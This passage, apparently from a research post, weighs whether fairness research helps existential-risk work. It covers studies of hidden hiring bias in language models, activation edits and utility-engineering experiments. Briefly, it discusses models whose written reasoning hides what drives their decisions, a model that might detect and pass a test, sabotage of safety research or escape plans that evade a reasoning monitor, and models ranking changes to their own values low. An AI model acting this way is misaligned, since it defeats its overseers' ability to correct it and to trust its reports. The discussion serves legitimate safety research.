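Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, argue that few people match either of the two stereotypes in this quarrel, which they call "Ethics" and "Alignment". They find that both sides want strong regulation, fear that design flaws will become harder to reverse once they are built in, and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. But they also find that people on the ethics side generally consider uncontrollable AI extremely unlikely for the foreseeable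 future, and give more weight than the alignment side does to those who already bear the worst burdens.

Some on the ethics side reject an alliance because they believe that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Bristow and colleagues describe how such talk could attract investors and staff by making a company's products sound powerful. It could also let executives appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on the systems they already sell. Researchers could therefore help companies without intending to. Bristow and colleagues believe that opponents of bridging the divide are a minority, but give no count.

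AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but sees little room for conversation with longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Loi and colleagues write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as calculations about future generations make preventing extinction outweigh every present harm. They also say that longtermists focus on risks that "don't threaten current business models."

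The remark about business models is fair to some technical research, which companies can fund and advertise without hurting their sales. It does not fit the 2023 letter, whose proposed six-month halt would have interrupted the companies' main activity, or the California lawsuit, which seeks much more than a pause.

The complaint about calculation is harder for an existential-risk organization to answer, and fairness research would not answer it. An organization that studied hiring algorithms in the hope of winning allies against extinction would still be treating discrimination as less important than extinction, which is the ranking AlgorithmWatch objects to. If the organization were honest about its motives, the project might even confirm the suspicion.

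AI safety and AI ethics researchers now publish little work together. In the network of authors that Roytburg and Miller studied, 83.1% of co-author ties joined people from the same side and 16.9% joined people from different sides. The separation is real, because their figures imply that about half of the ties would have stayed within one side if authors had picked partners at random. But the result depends on how the study treated mixed authors, who work on both safety and ethics. The percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network fit together exactly if there are only two groups, so the study apparently either left mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. They were more than half of the authors in question, so counting them differently could change the result considerably.

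Roytburg and Miller also call the existing links fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two sides. That is less striking than it sounds, because almost any network of co-authors depends on a few very prolific people. The figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

The scarcity of joint papers could mean that a new collaboration would be unusually valuable, or that collaborations are unusually hard to form. It is also weak evidence about political cooperation, since two groups can support the same bill without writing a paper together. Bristow and colleagues list several open letters as examples of broad collaboration. One called for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, which the final law does. Another asked for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems,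 whether for bias or for dangerous abilities. This kind of cooperation is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind.

### Whether cooperation is enough

To join these campaigns, an existential-risk organization had to read a draft, negotiate the wording and sign, but it didn't have to do fairness research. If joining takes 2% of its budget, the rest of its work must improve by only about 2% to break even under the formula, compared with 25% for an organization that spends a fifth of its budget on fairness research with no direct relevance.

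Potential allies often ask for something that takes even less effort. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people on the ethics side want the other camp to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, even if the risk is real. The LessWrong post *Jack Clark on the realities of AI policy* discusses remarks by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said it is hard to bring everyone into the same discussion because some people who work on AGI policy ignore or minimize immediate harms. A reader replied that AGI people feel ignored too, and urged everyone to speak up for both kinds of work. An organization can do that without hiring anyone. Remarks like Larks's description of bias concerns as "essentially political" make cooperation harder.

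Courtesy will not satisfy every critic. Silva found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none names Black communities. This is partly because the definitions class most work on social bias in language models as ethics. But Silva and Oduro object to the field's idea of catastrophe, which they think leaves out what racism does to Black people, and they want AI evaluation to be accountable to Black communities. To win over people who hold this view, an existential-risk organization would have to change what it studies, and even that might not be enough.

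Some joint projects also require expertise in fairness. If a government asks a coalition to draft one testing standard that covers both discrimination and loss of control, someone has to know how to measure discrimination. The existential-risk group could learn, but its partner presumably knows already, which is a large part of the reason to have a partner.

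## Whether research on bias helps with aligning advanced AI

An existential-risk organization might gain allies from fairness work whatever the research found, but whether the work passes Larks's read-through test depends on the findings. In the 2018 review, Larks accepted that people could in theory learn from bias how complex human values are and how hard it is to align a machine with them, but doubted that they did in practice.

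### Stating what we want

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who will probably default, and two groups of applicants default at different rates. It sounds reasonable to require that flags be right equally often in both groups, that the model miss the same share of defaulters in each group, and that it wrongly flag the same share of those who would have repaid.

Let p be the share of a group that defaults (its base rate), PPV the share of flags that are right, and FNR the share of defaulters the model misses (the false negative rate). The model then correctly flags a fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group. Those correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so the wrong ones come to p(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the share who repay, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

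FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a model's positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged applicants who would default) and false negative rate (FNR, the share of defaulters it misses) are the same in two groups but the default rates differ, the false positive rates have to differ too. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4. In the first group, 500 people would default. The model flags 300 of them, along with 200 of the 500 who would repay, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 200 people would default. The model flags 120 of them, along with 80 of the 800 who would repay, a false positive rate of 10%. An applicant who would repay is therefore four times as likely to be denied a loan in the first group as in the second.

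The bank can bring the first group's rate down to 10% only by giving up one of the other demands. If the model still catches 60% of defaulters in that group, about 86% of its flags there must be correct, compared with 60% in the second group. If only 60% of its flags there are correct, it must miss 85% of the first group's defaulters. More data will not let the bank meet all the demands unless it makes the model accurate enough never to flag anyone who would have repaid.

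So an engineer told only to make the model fair does not yet have a specification. A system that learns values from people's answers has the same problem, because people may endorse all three demands when asked about each one separately. The system will then have to violate one, perhaps without anyone noticing which. This result is relevant to value learning, but it takes only a page of algebra to explain, and an existential-risk organization can use it without doing more research of this kind.

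Once the bank has chosen a criterion, it can check the model by counting loans. The example also leaves out what worries AGI researchers most, which is that a much more capable system might understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else. Choosing among definitions of fairness would not prevent that. People can also agree that a machine should let them switch it off without first agreeing on what a fair loan is.

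### Hidden bias as a test for safety tools

Safety researchers can use bias more directly, to test tools they hope to apply to more dangerous systems. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models read résumés and decide whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names to signal race or gender and kept the rest of the résumé the same. They also told the models not to discriminate, using four wordings of the instruction.

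Those instructions worked in a bare setting, as they had in earlier studies. The bias appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from 2% to 11%. The largest gaps across all models were about 12%, and they consistently favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's company description left gaps of similar size.

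None of this showed in the models' written reasoning. Keyword searches and a review by another model, GPT-4o, found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also checked 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no acknowledgment of the signal.

That result matters for AGI because many safety researchers hope to catch a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes down. *Race and gender bias*, a LessWrong post about the study by its authors, points out that earlier tests of such reasoning were often contrived. Researchers would give the model a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and check whether the model acknowledged using it, whereas nobody planted the bias in the hiring study.

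Karvonen and Marks had more success inside the models. As a language model reads, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. They ran a separate set of invented scenarios through each model, averaged the activations for each demographic group, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction representing race or gender. If u is that direction, scaled to length one, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit replaces each activation v with

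v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction. The edit sets this value to the midpoint for every activation, so it no longer differs between candidates. The gaps always fell below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The edit worked even when the résumés had no names and signaled race only through membership in a college's alumni group. Scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by less than half a point for two models and by 3.7 points for the worst affected. Karvonen and Marks tried the edit only on four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and change.

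This study passes Larks's test about as clearly as a study of bias can. In the break-even example, its r would be well above zero. But it passes because of what it shows about reading and editing models, and a different hidden behavior might have worked as well. One reader of the LessWrong post doubted that bias was a good choice. The post presents it as a flaw that companies had worked hard to remove, but the reader suspected that they had little reason to, since a slight tilt toward women and Black candidates protects them from the accusation they fear most. If so, the study is weaker evidence about whether unwanted behavior survives serious efforts to remove it.

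The main limit is that Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for. They could change the name on a résumé and see whether the decision changed. Nobody has a matching pair of inputs that would expose an unknown aim, or two sets of examples to average into a direction for it. The LessWrong post concedes that race and gender are unusually easy to isolate and that such methods have often done worse than plain instructions elsewhere. A hiring decision is also simple enough for a model to make before it writes any explanation. The post suggests that a model planning to escape from a data center might have to write its plan down, where a monitor could see it. A model that wanted to sabotage safety research could do so less visibly, for instance by choosing poor settings for an experiment.

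Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, removed part of this limit. Their program has a language model read about thirty inputs and guess which features might sway the tested model's decisions. It then writes two versions of many applications, one with the suspected feature and one without, and checks whether the decisions change. It reports a hidden bias if the effect is statistically significant and the tested model cites the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

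Arcuschin and colleagues tried this on seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. The program found the race and gender effects again, at roughly 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring, and also found influences that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. In two applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

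So researchers no longer have to name the bias in advance, though a model still has to guess it. The method also assumes that the system behaves the same way in thousands of test cases as it does in use. A system that recognized the test could treat both versions alike to pass it. The models in these two studies had no evident reason to do that. An experiment described in the LessWrong post comes a little closer to that situation. Arditi and colleagues trained models to approve every Canadian loan applicant, and the models did not state this rule in their reasoning. But a model that leaves out a learned rule may not be trying to defeat an investigator, so detecting the rule is weak evidence that researchers could detect one that a model was trying to hide.

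Demographic bias is also an unstable target for testing tools. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares fourteen models and reports that the racial gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 percentage points in favor of White applicants in 2023 to 0.61 points in favor of Black applicants in 2024, with no significant gap in 2026. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in a job advertisement can shift a model toward non-White candidates, while coded phrases about cultural fit can shift it against them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as race or gender did.

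Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in models that had looked fair in a simpler test, and the results of Vohra and Ravikiran's comparisons depended on the form of the question. A model that behaves well in one artificial test for dangerous behavior, such as deception, may likewise behave differently in real use.

### Unequal treatment as evidence of values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that some unequal treatment by AI models reflects a broader system of values that the models acquire in training without anyone intending it. A biased hiring decision may therefore be more than a quirk of one task. Most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and they present their results as a sign that the old problem of value learning remains.

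They showed models two outcomes at a time and required them to choose one. From many such choices they estimated an average utility μ and a spread σ for each outcome, so that the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. If one set of numbers predicts the choices well, the choices are coherent. Larger models were more coherent. The largest almost never preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

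Some of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equaled one Japanese life. On these curves, utility rises by the same amount each time the number of lives grows tenfold, so a gap of that amount between two countries becomes a ratio of ten to one. The ratio therefore depends on how slowly utility rises with the number of lives, as well as on the gap in utility between the countries.

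In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that the forced choice had created the ranking. They asked GPT-4o about pairs drawn from eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favored some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, it chose that every time. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of 24 models, likewise reports that when models could answer that two options were equal or that it depended, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, varying by model.

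This doesn't entirely refute the finding. Companies train models to give inoffensive answers, and "No preference" is the inoffensive answer here. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny favoring any country if asked directly. A model with no leaning should also have chosen roughly at random when forced to pick, and these choices were too consistent for that. How much the ranking matters depends on whether it affects anything else the model does.

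Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models. They first confirmed that the models' forced choices were coherent. Rankings fitted to those choices predicted 94% of new choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, framed as competitions. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country.

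Zhou and Ackerman found no detectable difference in the quality of models' work when the prize was a higher-ranked outcome. Other models, judging the work without knowing what was at stake, preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The test could detect changes in effort, since the judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the researchers simply urged the models to do well. Quality fell when the prize was plainly harmful.

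A ranking that does not affect an essay could still affect a decision. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations. If an aid agency relied on such advice, the unequal treatment would do harm, whether or not the model had anything like a goal. For AGI, the essay result is mildly reassuring about present models, and it weakens the claim that forced choices show what a model will work toward.

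Research on bias also bears on questions much closer to existential risk. Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to study whether models object to having their values changed, and found that larger models ranked such changes lower. Few people know what numbers to expect from a healthy model on that question. But almost everyone expects a model to value people of different nationalities equally, so an odd result there prompts researchers to check the method. Those checks gave reason to be careful with the other results too.

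### Critch's case for fairness research

In the 2020 post *Some AI research areas*, Critch rated ten fields by how much they help prevent extinction. Fairness in machine learning got 6 out of 10. Interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, got 8, and preference learning, which is close to value learning, got 1. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

Larks found the assessment "a little credulous," and the two also disagreed about how bias research might help. The only merit Larks granted it was its connection to value learning. Critch thought that companies would work on learning preferences anyway, because they want to sell things, and that progress on it would speed up the release of powerful systems. Critch valued fairness research because once researchers have found a way to meet a public demand, AI companies can less credibly claim that meeting it is technically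 impossible. Critch also thought that every demand companies meet makes it more normal for society to govern AI.

The loan example supports part of this. A law that required all three kinds of equality would be impossible to obey, and lawmakers can learn this from fairness research in time to write a better one. In the hiring study, instructions against bias seemed to work until someone added a company's name, which supports Critch's warning to researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were. But a company could meet a demand to remove race from hiring decisions and still truthfully say that it did not know how to keep control of a superhuman system. Critch acknowledged that most fairness research had not been done with existential safety in mind. A score of 6 seems generous for the field as it was, though perhaps not for the work Critch hoped it would take up.

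Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with those of 1,780 on AI safety to find problems the two fields already share. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that have already occurred, and safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. The main shared concerns were transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

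Bias is not on that list. Research on bias and research on alignment overlap in what researchers need, such as access to a system and results that others can repeat. Even there, the same word can refer to different work. "Transparency" may mean publishing where a dataset came from or working out what a model's activations represent. The list gives an existential-risk organization more reason to work on interpretability, and to try its methods on hiring models when these are a convenient test, than to start a fairness program.

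Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that when the fields divide the work and researchers stop reading each other's papers, one field ends up repeating work the other has already done. The edit in the hiring study is an example of how reading across fields can help. Karvonen and Marks connect it to older research on erasing protected attributes, such as gender, from a model's internal representations. They took the version they used from a paper on why language models refuse some requests, which is a safety question.
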